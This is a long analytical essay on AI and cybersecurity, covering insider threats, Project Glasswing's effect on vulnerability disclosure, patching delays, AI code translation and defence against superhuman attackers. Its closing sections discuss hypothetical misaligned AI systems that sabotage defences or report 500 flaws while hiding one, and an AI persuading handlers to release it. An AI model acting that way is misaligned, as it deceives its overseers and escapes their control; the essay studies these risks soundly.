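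Limiting access works for programs too. A scanner that runs unknown packages to check whether they are malicious shouldn't hold credentials for the rest of the company. If the scanner that ran Mythos 5's package had held no such credentials, the model would have had much less to steal.

All three methods are well established, so the difficulty is getting organisations to adopt and maintain them. Among suppliers whose cloud accounts lacked a properly secured second login step, Verizon found that only 23% had fully fixed the problem. Resolving half of the findings of weak passwords and badly set permissions took almost eight months.

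### Bribery, coercion and a compromised reviewer

Some attackers can pay or threaten an employee to let them in, rather than deceive one, or take the place of the person who approves code. Kutscher reports that criminals bribed employees and contractors for access in 2025, and that most of the malicious insiders Mandiant found were North Korean IT workers hired under false or stolen identities. A company would give such a worker a passkey on the first day.

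| Method | Bribed employee | Coerced employee | Compromised reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkeys | Little help, because the employee can log in and hand over control | Little help, for the same reason | No help, because the reviewer has a genuine passkey |
| Reproducible builds | Expose one dishonest builder if others rebuild the program | The same | No help if the source code itself is hostile |
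| Least privilege | Limits what the employee can sell | Limits what the employee can give up | Helps only if the approved code runs with little access |

Least privilege does best because it limits the damage whatever the employee's reasons. It also raises the attacker's cost per customer. A $200,000 bribe to an employee who can open all 200,000 customers' files costs $1 per customer. If the employee can open only 200 files, the same bribe costs $1,000 per customer, and most criminals would look for another target.

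An employee who is coerced into helping an attacker usually wants the attack to fail. If large downloads are delayed by a day, that employee may find a chance to warn somebody. A bribed employee will keep quiet during the delay and hope that nobody checks.

However, somebody has to be able to change the permissions, and that person is worth far more to an attacker. The usual answer is to require two people to approve any important change. How much this helps depends on how many people can approve. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of winning over each approver, by whatever means:

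| People who can approve | One approval needed | Two approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3% |

With 20 possible approvers, the attacker still has about a one in four chance of finding two who will cooperate. With five, the chance falls to about one in 44. Both figures are optimistic for the defender because they are calculated as if approvers act independently. An attacker who controls one approver's account can use it to ask a colleague for a favour.

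A compromised reviewer is the hardest case for all three methods. Tan could log in legitimately and publish releases that distributors trusted. The login server loaded the compression library into its own process, which gave the backdoor the server's access, even though compressing data requires almost none. Running the library in a separate process with few privileges would have made the backdoor much less useful.

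A reviewer may also be able to weaken such limits. According to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, after the discovery Collin repaired what he called a "sabotaged" check for Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up access it doesn't need. So someone other than the reviewer has to control the limits, and a second person has to read each change. For XZ, that second person would have been Collin, who had accepted Tan's help because he didn't have time to do the work himself.

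## Does AI strengthen hardening more than it strengthens attack?

An AI model that finds the over-long read in the download service is as useful to a thief as to the engineer who wants to fix it. Who benefits depends on who has the better model, how early they get it and how quickly they can act on what it finds. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving a strong model only to selected defenders, and there are now about six months of figures on the results.

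### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. Anthropic gave the other partners Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source software, but did not release the model to the public. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

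Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, so the partners had limited time to fix what they could. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations joined in June. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

### Thirteen firms with access and 267 without

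The best evidence on what this head start achieved comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares 13 firms that had Mythos Preview (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms. The Chinese firms could not get access because Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025. They did have Chinese models, but weaker ones. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and one of the best Chinese models scored 21.4.

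Mosk counted the vulnerabilities that each firm's products had in public records every month from October 2025 to September 2026, then compared growth rates. If disclosures at the firms with access had tripled while those at the Chinese firms grew by half, for example, he would attribute a doubling to access. His main equation is

log(1 + *N*) = firm's usual level + effect of the month + *β* × access

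where *N* is the number of vulnerabilities and access is 1 for a firm that has the model and 0 otherwise. He estimated *β* at 0.784. Since *e*^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month.

The estimate doesn't depend on any one company, because leaving out each company in turn gives increases between about 100% and 140%. When Mosk repeated the analysis as if the programme had started a year earlier, he found no effect.

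Other comparisons give smaller numbers. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, disclosures rose by about 40%. That comparison stops in May 2026, because some of those firms may have gained access in June, so it misses the months when the increase was largest. The figure may also be lower because rich Western companies were already using public AI models to find bugs. Mosk also allowed for a separate jump in February, when Anthropic released the weaker Claude Opus 4.6, and this reduced the estimated effect of Mythos Preview to about 63%. That probably understates the effect, because the partners already had Mythos Preview in March and the adjustment counts that month towards the earlier model.

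Mosk also estimated the increase for different kinds of flaw. The percentages here are conversions of his estimates.

| Kind of flaw | Increase relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| All | 119% |
| Memory errors | 90% |
| Machine-verifiable flaws (memory errors, injection and others that a test can confirm) | 128% |
| Complex weaknesses (such as missing permission checks) | 105% |
| High-impact flaws | 151% |
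| Flaws that a stranger can exploit remotely | 111% |

Complex weaknesses rose about as much as flaws that a crash or a test input can confirm. The differences between the rows are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. Earlier evidence that AI can find logic flaws came mostly from a few dozen test cases and Anthropic's own descriptions, while these figures come from public records from many companies.

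### Who found the extra flaws?

Mosk can't observe which flaws Mythos Preview found. The most direct sign that the model helped is a rise in the flaws found by firms' own staff. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 of these a month before it got access to the model and 32 a month afterwards. But reports from outsiders, who had no access, also rose, from about 18 a month to 54.

The firms' own finds therefore account for only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths if Mosk includes flaws that a firm published without crediting anyone. Most of the new outside reports came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some may have used public AI models and chosen the best-known American products to examine. If so, part of the 120% reflects the attention those products attract, although it would still be evidence that AI helps people who report flaws.

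Experienced outside researchers, by contrast, shifted towards other companies' products. After the programme began, those who had searched only Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about 2.5 times as many as before in other companies' products. Part of the decline may have started before the launch. Even so, the shift suggests that one company's AI search can improve other companies' security by freeing skilled people to examine their products.

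The extra disclosures didn't slow repairs, at least among the flaws Mosk could follow. Records from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software makers and notes how long each fix takes, let him rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users.

### Did attackers use them?

Publishing a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders, so doubling disclosures could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

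Mosk describes the fall in the exploited share as suggestive rather than established, because with only 13 firms in the programme his estimates may look more precise than they are. The share fell mainly because the firms disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. Of the flaws that Glasswing firms published each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. If disclosures rise from 380 a month to 630 and the number exploited stays at 6.5, the exploited share falls from 1.7% to 1.0% even if no attacks are prevented.

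Mosk's main comparison also relies on a small number of exploited flaws. Attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms'. These counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

If the model finds flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-days in these firms' products should eventually fall. It may be too early to see a fall, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the programme began. With only about four a month, even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year.

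In Mosk's results, however, the number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available attack code grew by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers have more ready-made tools than before, though they haven't yet used many of the new ones.

### Thousands of reports, hundreds of patches

Mosk's repair figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. According to the first update from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Mosk estimates about 470 extra disclosures a month across his 13 firms. The two groups differ, but most of the flaws the partners found were clearly still private, and possibly unfixed.

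Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 as real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers normally get 90 days to prepare a fix, and most of that time had not passed. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. Maintainers were also already overloaded, partly by worthless AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

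Later figures help distinguish between these explanations. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the total for all severities on the same day in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November total.

| Date and severity | Reported | Known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, high and critical | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 22 May, all | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
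| 2 November, all | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The 90-day period explains some of the delay, since the share for all severities doubled. But the number of reported flaws with no known patch also grew, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Over those 164 days Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. If it stopped reporting and maintainers kept the same pace, they would need nearly four more years to patch the rest. The true figure is lower if many patches went unnoticed, and maintainers may reasonably leave some minor flaws alone.

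Anthropic has also reported less than 10% of its findings, according to VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic told the maintainers. Those patches helped the projects, but they also show that other people can find the same flaws, and some of those people may be attackers.

Outsiders can't check most of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was troubled that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. He thought there was "something fishy about the data".

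Companies fixing their own code have moved much faster than open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws. They didn't have to persuade volunteers to read reports from strangers, so the main obstacle for open-source projects is probably that the people who check and approve fixes have too little time.

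### What attackers did in 2026

Google's threat intelligence group counts exploited flaws across all products, including those whose makers had no special access to AI. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the group's figures for January to August 2026, and *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) adds some of the monthly numbers.

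| Measure | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk | 28 in the year | 75 in eight months |

Zero-days account for less than half of the increase. Subtracting them shows that n-days, flaws that attackers first exploit after disclosure, rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published attack code, which would let them write working attacks sooner. This is plausible, but the counts alone can't confirm it, because monthly disclosures also doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, giving attackers more flaws to choose from.

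The rise in zero-days depends heavily on August, which had 22, compared with an average of about nine a month over the previous seven months. Mosk's zero-day comparison covers flaws published no later than June, so it can't show whether August was the beginning of a change or an unusual month.

In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gives two possible explanations for the modest rise in zero-days. AI may not yet be good enough to find many important new flaws, or governments and exploit brokers may be finding them and keeping them secret. He considers the second less likely. The Glasswing results are evidence against the first explanation for the best models, but it may be true of the models most attackers can get.

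Flaws that AI found were more serious on average. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI would let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes much of this difference to researchers pointing their AI agents at important software. Google's count also misses some flaws that AI found, because vulnerability records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without publishing a record.

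A defender's AI research agent, Hacktron, discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let strangers inject commands. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day. Google considers such cases an early indicator, but does not yet see an established trend.

The BeyondTrust flaw was an injection flaw, a class of bug that a design change can eliminate. If the product had always kept commands separate from users' text, attackers would have had no patch to study, and defenders would not have had to rush to install one.

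### Finding flaws and ending classes

Mosk's study measures how well AI helps people find flaws one at a time. We can't infer from it whether AI helps them eliminate a whole class of flaws, but it shows how much there would be to gain from doing so.

Memory errors made up 17.3% of all vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and September 2026, and 36.3% of those in Glasswing firms' products. The share is higher at these firms because they make operating systems, browsers and network software, much of it in languages such as C. Many of the other vulnerabilities are in website plug-ins and small web applications, where injection is more common.

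If the Glasswing firms moved all their code to a memory-safe language such as Rust and made no mistakes in the unsafe parts, they would prevent just over a third of their recorded flaws. Most of the extra flaws disclosed since April would remain. Mosk's estimates imply that, after gaining access, the average firm disclosed about 8 more memory errors a month and about 24 more flaws of other kinds, so memory errors made up only about a quarter of the increase.

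Counting flaws this way probably undervalues memory safety, since a memory error in a browser may matter far more than a dozen flaws in an internal website. But the count is a reason for defenders to use AI both to search for logic flaws and to replace unsafe code.

### Can AI rewrite the old code?

The main argument for leaving old C code alone has been that rewriting it is expensive. Android became safer mostly because its developers wrote new code in safer languages, which avoids the expense of rewriting but leaves old flaws in place for years. Cheap, reliable AI translation into those languages would weaken the argument for leaving the old code alone.

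A translator can keep the structure of the C program or redesign it. In the download service, the difference might look like this:

```rust
// Literal translation: the over-long read survives
unsafe { send_raw(c, data.as_ptr(), length) };

// Redesigned: the program refuses a length that is too large
match data.get(..length) {
    Some(part) => send_bytes(c, part),
    None => refuse(c),
}
```

The first version is valid Rust but has the same flaw as the C code, because it passes a bare memory address and an unchecked length. The second is safer, but the translator has to work out which data the address refers to and how long that data is. In a large program, that information may be in a different file or known only to the original programmer.

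DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) aims to produce Rust of the quality a skilled programmer would write. Achieving this would matter far more than building a tool that fills a program with `unsafe` blocks, but setting the goal is not evidence that anyone can reach it.

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes a small-scale trial in which AI helped rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. Libraries like this are good candidates because they handle untrusted files and have a narrow job. A tester can give the same thousand images to the old and new versions and compare the results.

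Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a much larger case. An AI-assisted port moved 535,496 lines in only 11 days from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, to Rust. But the port didn't eliminate undefined behaviour, the class of bugs in which a program performs an operation for which Rust guarantees no particular outcome, such as reading memory it has already freed. People reported such bugs in the Rust version. Safe Rust is supposed to make them impossible, so these reports usually point to a mistake in unsafe code.

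IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that human review is now the main bottleneck in AI translation. At 2,000 lines a day (an invented and fairly generous rate), one person would need about 268 working days to review what the AI produced in 11 days. Reviewing the 100 million lines of critical code that IFP mentions as a possible target would take about 200 person-years at the same rate. A large technology company could staff that work, but the volunteers who maintain many critical libraries could not.

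Automatically comparing the old and new programs can replace some of this review, but the two should behave differently wherever the old one had a memory error. They should behave the same everywhere else, so a perfect translation of the download service would still give customer 7 somebody else's file. An AI that tries to fix such mistakes while translating may introduce new ones, because it has to guess which behaviour the owner wanted.

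Alex Rebert, who works on memory safety at Google, considered how much time translation might save. Slides for an April 2026 conference, *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026), give 2060 as a possible date for achieving memory safety and raise the question of whether AI that made software work 10 to 100 times faster could bring it forward to 2035. That would shorten the wait from 34 years to nine, a factor of only about four. These dates are rough suggestions from a talk, but such a small gain would make sense if much of the remaining work isn't writing code.

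Rebert lists several problems that would remain after a "great rewrite". Browsers contain engines that turn a web page's JavaScript into machine instructions while the page is open. Engineers can write the engine in Rust, but Rust's compiler can't check the instructions the engine generates. Operating systems have to control hardware in ways that no language can verify. Some C and C++ libraries would also remain in use, and the new code would have to work with them.

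If AI progress levels off before a rewrite is practical, Rebert sees more value in hardware such as CHERI, which can check memory accesses in code that a company doesn't own and can't change. Software can also check memory accesses, but his slides cite estimates that Fil-C, a compiler that adds these checks to C programs, makes them use up to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory.

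### What slows defenders down

A patch protects only the people who install it, and Mosk has no data on how many did. Suppose that every 30 days, half of the remaining unpatched users install the patch. If attackers take 30 days to turn the patch into an attack, half of the users are still exposed when it arrives. If AI helps attackers do this in four days, 91% are still exposed. Most users would then be no safer, even if the defenders' AI had found the flaw first.

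Organisations have good reasons to delay installing updates. A hospital has to test whether an update will stop its equipment from working, and a factory may be able to restart its machines only twice a year. AI can write tests and suggest what order to install updates in, but it can't provide the spare machine a small firm needs for testing them.

Deciding which patches to install first is difficult because attackers exploit so few flaws. Google saw attackers exploit only one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. A company whose products account for 2% of August's disclosures would have had about 215 flaws to fix that month, and at that rate attackers would exploit one every two months on average. Google's researchers recommend using information about current attacks to decide which flaws to fix first, which helps, but that information arrives only after someone else has been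 attacked.

Old devices are worse off, because many of their makers have stopped writing patches. Mosk found that the exploited flaws in Chinese products were mostly in routers and cameras, and the first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication. Investigators may have noticed those attacks late, or attackers may have seen no need to hurry because they know that owners rarely update such devices.

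A rewrite that eliminates a class of bugs also has to reach users, and it will never reach a router whose maker has gone out of business. Where it does reach them, it has two advantages over a stream of patches. Users install it once and no longer need an urgent update for every memory error in the old code. And because so much of the program has changed, an attacker who compares the old and new versions learns little about where to find a particular flaw.

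AI also adds to the defenders' work by producing new code. In the tests of AI-written permission rules, models left the ownership condition out of 60% of the rules that needed it. The software that companies use to run AI also has flaws. Google tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities in AI-related products in the first eight months of 2026, about half of them in frameworks that coordinate AI agents. Attackers have exploited only a handful of these vulnerabilities so far.

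Whether extra code leaves defenders worse off depends on how fast they find and fix the flaws in it. In the earlier example, a system had 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and fixing a fifth of them each year balanced the 200 new ones. If AI coding raises the number of new flaws to 300 a year and AI searching raises the share fixed each year to half, the total falls towards 600. If the share fixed rises only to a quarter, the total climbs towards 1,200. Eliminating a class of bugs reduces the number of new flaws, and nobody has to find or fix the ones it prevents.

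### What slows attackers down

Attackers usually can't read the source code of services that run only on their owner's machines, and most have worse models than defenders do. Mosk reports a UK government estimate that the leading Chinese models perform as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, freely available models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026. On 2 November, 88% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. A head start of several months helps a company that can fix its own code in weeks, but it was too short for many open-source volunteers.

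Criminals can get around limits on access to models. Google found an attacker's server running a system called exploit_agent on several locally hosted models, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026). Nobody can cut off a model on the attacker's own machine. Other criminals run models on stolen accounts at someone else's expense. Rediff mentions fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, which suggests that the price of a search doesn't limit every attacker.

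Google calls the exploit_agent case the first attack it has observed in which an AI system discovered and exploited flaws without human help. The system compared software before and after security patches to work out what the maker had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack. "Discovered" overstates at least part of what it did, because a defender had already found those flaws. The case is better evidence that AI can exploit slow patching than that it can find zero-days on its own.

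Attackers also have to break into each target separately. A software maker can fix a flaw once for every customer who updates, but an intruder who gets into one company's network must find its valuable data, then start again at the next company. AI agents reduce the work this takes. Google saw one attacker use a customised agent system to look for weaknesses in organisations across Asia between late August and early October. The flaws such systems find are still relatively simple, so a target with well-maintained software and no obvious mistakes probably keeps some protection for now.

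### Schneier's forecast from 2018

Schneier predicted in 2018 that AI would eventually help defence more than attack. He argued that software makers could search their programs during development and fix flaws before release, so attackers would find much less to exploit. He expected a dangerous period first, while everybody still depended on old code. He also thought defenders had more to gain from automation because they relied more on people than attackers did.

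Francis deSouza, a Google Cloud executive, made much the same forecast in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (April 2026). He expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once companies build these models into their development work, but sees a critical period of risk before then.

The results so far fit the dangerous period better than the long-term promise. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that defenders find, as Schneier expected. But it has automated finding flaws much faster than checking, approving and installing fixes, so defenders are still limited by how fast people can do that work. Attackers exploited more flaws in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

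Neither Mosk nor Google measured how many flaws a maker removes before release, which Schneier considered most important. A flaw removed before release needs no public record or patch, so an attacker has no patched and unpatched versions to compare. Searching before release shares this advantage with eliminating a class of bugs. But the maker has to repeat the search for every release, and the search protects users only from attackers whose models are no better than the maker's.

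## What changes when the attacker is far more capable than any human?

In 2026 most attackers had weaker AI models than the companies they were attacking, which protected many defenders. An attacker far more capable than any human would not have this handicap. Protections that depend on the defender being cleverer, faster or better staffed would stop working, and defenders would have to rely on systems in which even a perfect search would find no exploitable bugs.

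Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the difference an attacker's intelligence makes in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. A trillion machines, each trying a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang, would have tried only about 4 × 10³⁸ and would almost certainly have found nothing. An attacker who understands the program may be able to construct a bad input directly. But if the program has no bad inputs, it doesn't matter that the attacker is cleverer than the defender.

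### Which assumptions could break?

In practice, nobody can be certain that a system has no bad inputs, because every protection depends on assumptions. The table gives the main assumption at risk for each protection, and whether an attacker would need speed, numbers (many attempts or many copies) or insight to break it. Hardware isolation means that a chip stops one program from accessing another's memory.

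| Protection | Assumption at risk | How an attacker could break it | What would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checking | The compiler and all unsafe code are correct | Find a mistake that reviewers missed | Insight, with numbers to read more code |
| Proof | The specification, the checker and the model of the hardware are right | Use an effect that the model leaves out | Insight |
| Cryptography | Certain mathematical problems are hard | Find a fast way to solve one | Insight |
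| Hardware isolation | The chip behaves as its makers describe | Discover a new leak like Spectre, or hide a flaw in the chip at the factory | Insight, or access to a supplier |
| Passkeys | The customer's device is sound, and the help desk never replaces a key for the wrong person | Take over the device, or keep calling the help desk | Insight for the device, numbers for the help desk |
| Human judgement | People notice a deception in time | Tailor a different story to each of thousands of people | All three |

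Speed matters mainly in the last row, because the other protections don't depend on anyone reacting. Yudkowsky advises designers never to rely on a disaster being slower than the operator. If the download service starts a very large download and relies on somebody to stop it, a fast attacker will finish first. Requiring a person's approval before any such download removes that advantage, but the attacker can still deceive the person into approving the wrong request.

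Using more machines doesn't help an attacker break good cryptography either. A common size for a secret key is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. A trillion machines each testing a trillion keys a second would need about 11 million years to try them all. Researchers broke the SIKE encryption method with a mathematical shortcut rather than by trying every key.

Insight often means noticing an assumption that nobody knew they were making. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on how hackers think, quotes Bruce Schneier's story about a toy ant farm. The buyer writes an address on a card that comes in the box, and the company posts the ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier was more interested in the fact that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote down. Ordinary users check that correct requests work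 but forget to check whether incorrect ones work too.

Adkins, Evron and Schneier argue at Schneier on Security that AI agents need to excel at only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful, though they expect agents to excel at all four eventually. An attacker with superhuman speed and numbers but ordinary insight would overwhelm help desks and monitoring teams, but well-built cryptography and proofs would probably withstand it.

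### The case for verified foundations

Some people conclude that defenders should rebuild computing on foundations that hold however intelligent the attacker is. George Hotz, a programmer known for breaking the iPhone's locks, raised formally verified software in a debate with Yudkowsky in August 2023, though he admitted that he had struggled to write proofs himself. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he wrote that the crux of the debate was probably whether AI systems would look like formal systems or "inscrutable weight matrices", and that he expected weight matrices, perhaps forever. If so, people may be able to prove things about the software that an AI attacks, but not about the AI.

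Peterson, Miller and Duettmann gave the most detailed version of this position in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017). They argued that the security of a formally secure system doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence. A system secured before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks, should therefore stay secure afterwards. They thought most of the necessary techniques, including capabilities (the idea behind CHERI), had existed since the 1960s and 1970s. Their best example was the seL4 microkernel.

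They also warned that a proof about a chip's design is worth little if the factory built a different chip, and that no proof about software can protect against a trapdoor in the hardware. They suggested using chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, and giving each one a different random layout. A saboteur at the factory would not know where the important circuits would end up, and a change big enough to affect most layouts would be visible under an electron microscope. However, such a processor would be at least ten times slower than an ordinary one, and they believed companies would rarely adopt a security measure that adds even 3% overhead.

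Peterson and colleagues were less worried about people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that a superintelligent AI on a perfectly secure computer might persuade its handlers to release it. They could not rule this out, but thought it implausible that handlers would be so gullible, and suggested experiments to measure it. Since then, AI has out-argued world champion debaters, which is a reason to take Bostrom's warning more seriously. However, changing someone's mind about a policy is much easier than getting a trained handler to break a rule.

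### The assumptions nobody sees

Yudkowsky agrees that a system with no bad inputs would withstand any attacker, but he doubts that most engineers would know whether they had built one. In MIRI's dialogue he contrasts "ordinary paranoia", imagining attacks and blocking them, with a security mindset, removing assumptions so the attacks don't matter.

His example is a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid engineer encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. An attacker who can read the whole disk gets both, and hiding seven keys in seven places would hardly help, because the attacker could find them all the same way. A better engineer stops relying on the file staying secret and stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check against but can't turn back into the password.

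Even this still assumes that customers choose good passwords. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker with the stolen file could try every password of eight lowercase letters in under four minutes. Passkeys remove that assumption too, because customers no longer choose a secret.

The download service could go further by having each customer's device encrypt files before uploading them, so that the server never has a readable copy. An attacker who exploited an over-long read or a missing permission check, or bribed an employee, would then get only encrypted data. But the service could no longer search files for a customer or recover them after a lost key. The attacker would also target customers' devices or try to secretly change the encryption program.

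A second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), applies this reasoning to whole systems. Every part that an attacker can reach has to be robust, as does every part it interacts with, and every part that interacts with those in turn. Yudkowsky writes that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, does, because OpenBSD's developers couldn't review that much code. For a new kind of system, he expects security to add at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less.

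In a 2022 post on what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AI, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes raised a related worry about systems that nobody hardens. How well the best systems are protected may matter less than whether badly protected ones exist.

The logic of verified foundations holds despite these objections. The disagreement is over whether people can find all the assumptions that matter, and whether they will do the work in enough places.

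### Buterin's long-run optimism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky or most security experts. His essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) discusses a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone. In it, he argues that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence.

Like Schneier in 2018, he expects developers to search new code before they release it, but he thinks highly intelligent bug-finders and proof tools will leave attackers nothing to find. He admits that an attacker with sole access to such a tool would find many bugs in the short term. He also cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because the figures came from an AI research tool's survey and apply only to software written with the best security techniques.

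Buterin thinks some bugs will survive because human intentions are complicated and hard to state, and others because companies will prefer new features to perfect security in parts of their software that aren't critical. He says neither reason applies to bugs that would let an attacker take full control of "the thing keeping us alive".

That is probably right about full control, which engineers can define precisely. But an attacker may not need full control. A water company's engineers must be able to change the chemical dose from their desks, and an attacker with a stolen login could do the same. Which doses are acceptable, who may set them and what should happen in an emergency are questions of intention, so Buterin's first exception covers more of critical systems than he acknowledges.

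He has another argument for people who disagree with him about today's software. The scenario includes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they can't write code without such flaws, he argues, superintelligence must be far weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks secure code is impossible in principle, but in practice it matters whether those copies work for the defender.

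### If defenders have equally capable AI

A defender as capable as the attacker has the advantage in new code, because the defender searches it first. Suppose a program has 30 flaws and a single search by either side finds 90% of them. One search before release leaves three flaws. If repeated searches are independent, three searches leave an average of 0.03 flaws. If every search instead misses the same three flaws, an equally capable attacker is likely to miss them too.

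The advantage is much smaller for code that people already use, because defenders have to install the fix as well as find the flaw. Access to AI as capable as the attacker's also does little for an organisation that doesn't use it. In a discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared, to show that people often fail to build defences they could build. Large software companies have been quicker to use AI to find bugs, but volunteers and small firms have not kept up.

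### If defenders are some months behind

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks that a defender whose AI was six months behind the attacker's would probably lose once AI was rapidly improving itself. The stronger AI might find a strategy the weaker one had missed, or sabotage the defender's countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader and at least one had a trustworthy AI, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

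Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, replied that a six-month delay seems fine because building physical infrastructure on a large scale takes years, both for an AI trying to take over and for its opponents. This makes sense for factories and robots but is less reassuring for software, because an attacker can copy a working exploit to a million machines without building anything.

How much a lag matters also depends on how fast AI is improving. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between leader and follower, but faster-than-exponential growth widens it. If some measure of ability doubles every four months, a leader who is six months ahead is always about 2.8 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. The worst case he described is a single leap, such as an algorithmic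 discovery that lets the leader find all the other improvements before anyone else.

A defender whose AI model is weaker than the attacker's is at the greatest disadvantage when hunting for bugs. A stronger model found far more flaws in Firefox than a weaker one had, so a defender with only the weaker model might have left hundreds of flaws for an attacker with the stronger one to find. But a valid proof is just as valid if an older model wrote it. A defender who is behind should therefore put more effort into removing classes of flaws and reducing what attackers can reach, and less into outsearching them. It would still be worse than the attacker at noticing missing assumptions.

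### If defenders can't trust their own AI

In the scenario's worse ending, people rely on superintelligent systems for defence, but all of these systems are misaligned, meaning their goals differ from those their makers intended. Kokotajlo expects such systems to fund impressive defensive projects while neglecting any that would stop the systems themselves. Another participant, abramdemski, pointed out that they could also produce poor versions of defensive projects.

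The simplest way to do this in software would be to review a million lines of code, report 500 real flaws and leave out one, since the owner would still see an excellent result. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list their own 50 most promising defences and treating any good idea that the AI had missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything, because people would disagree about whether an omission was sinister or just a difference of opinion.

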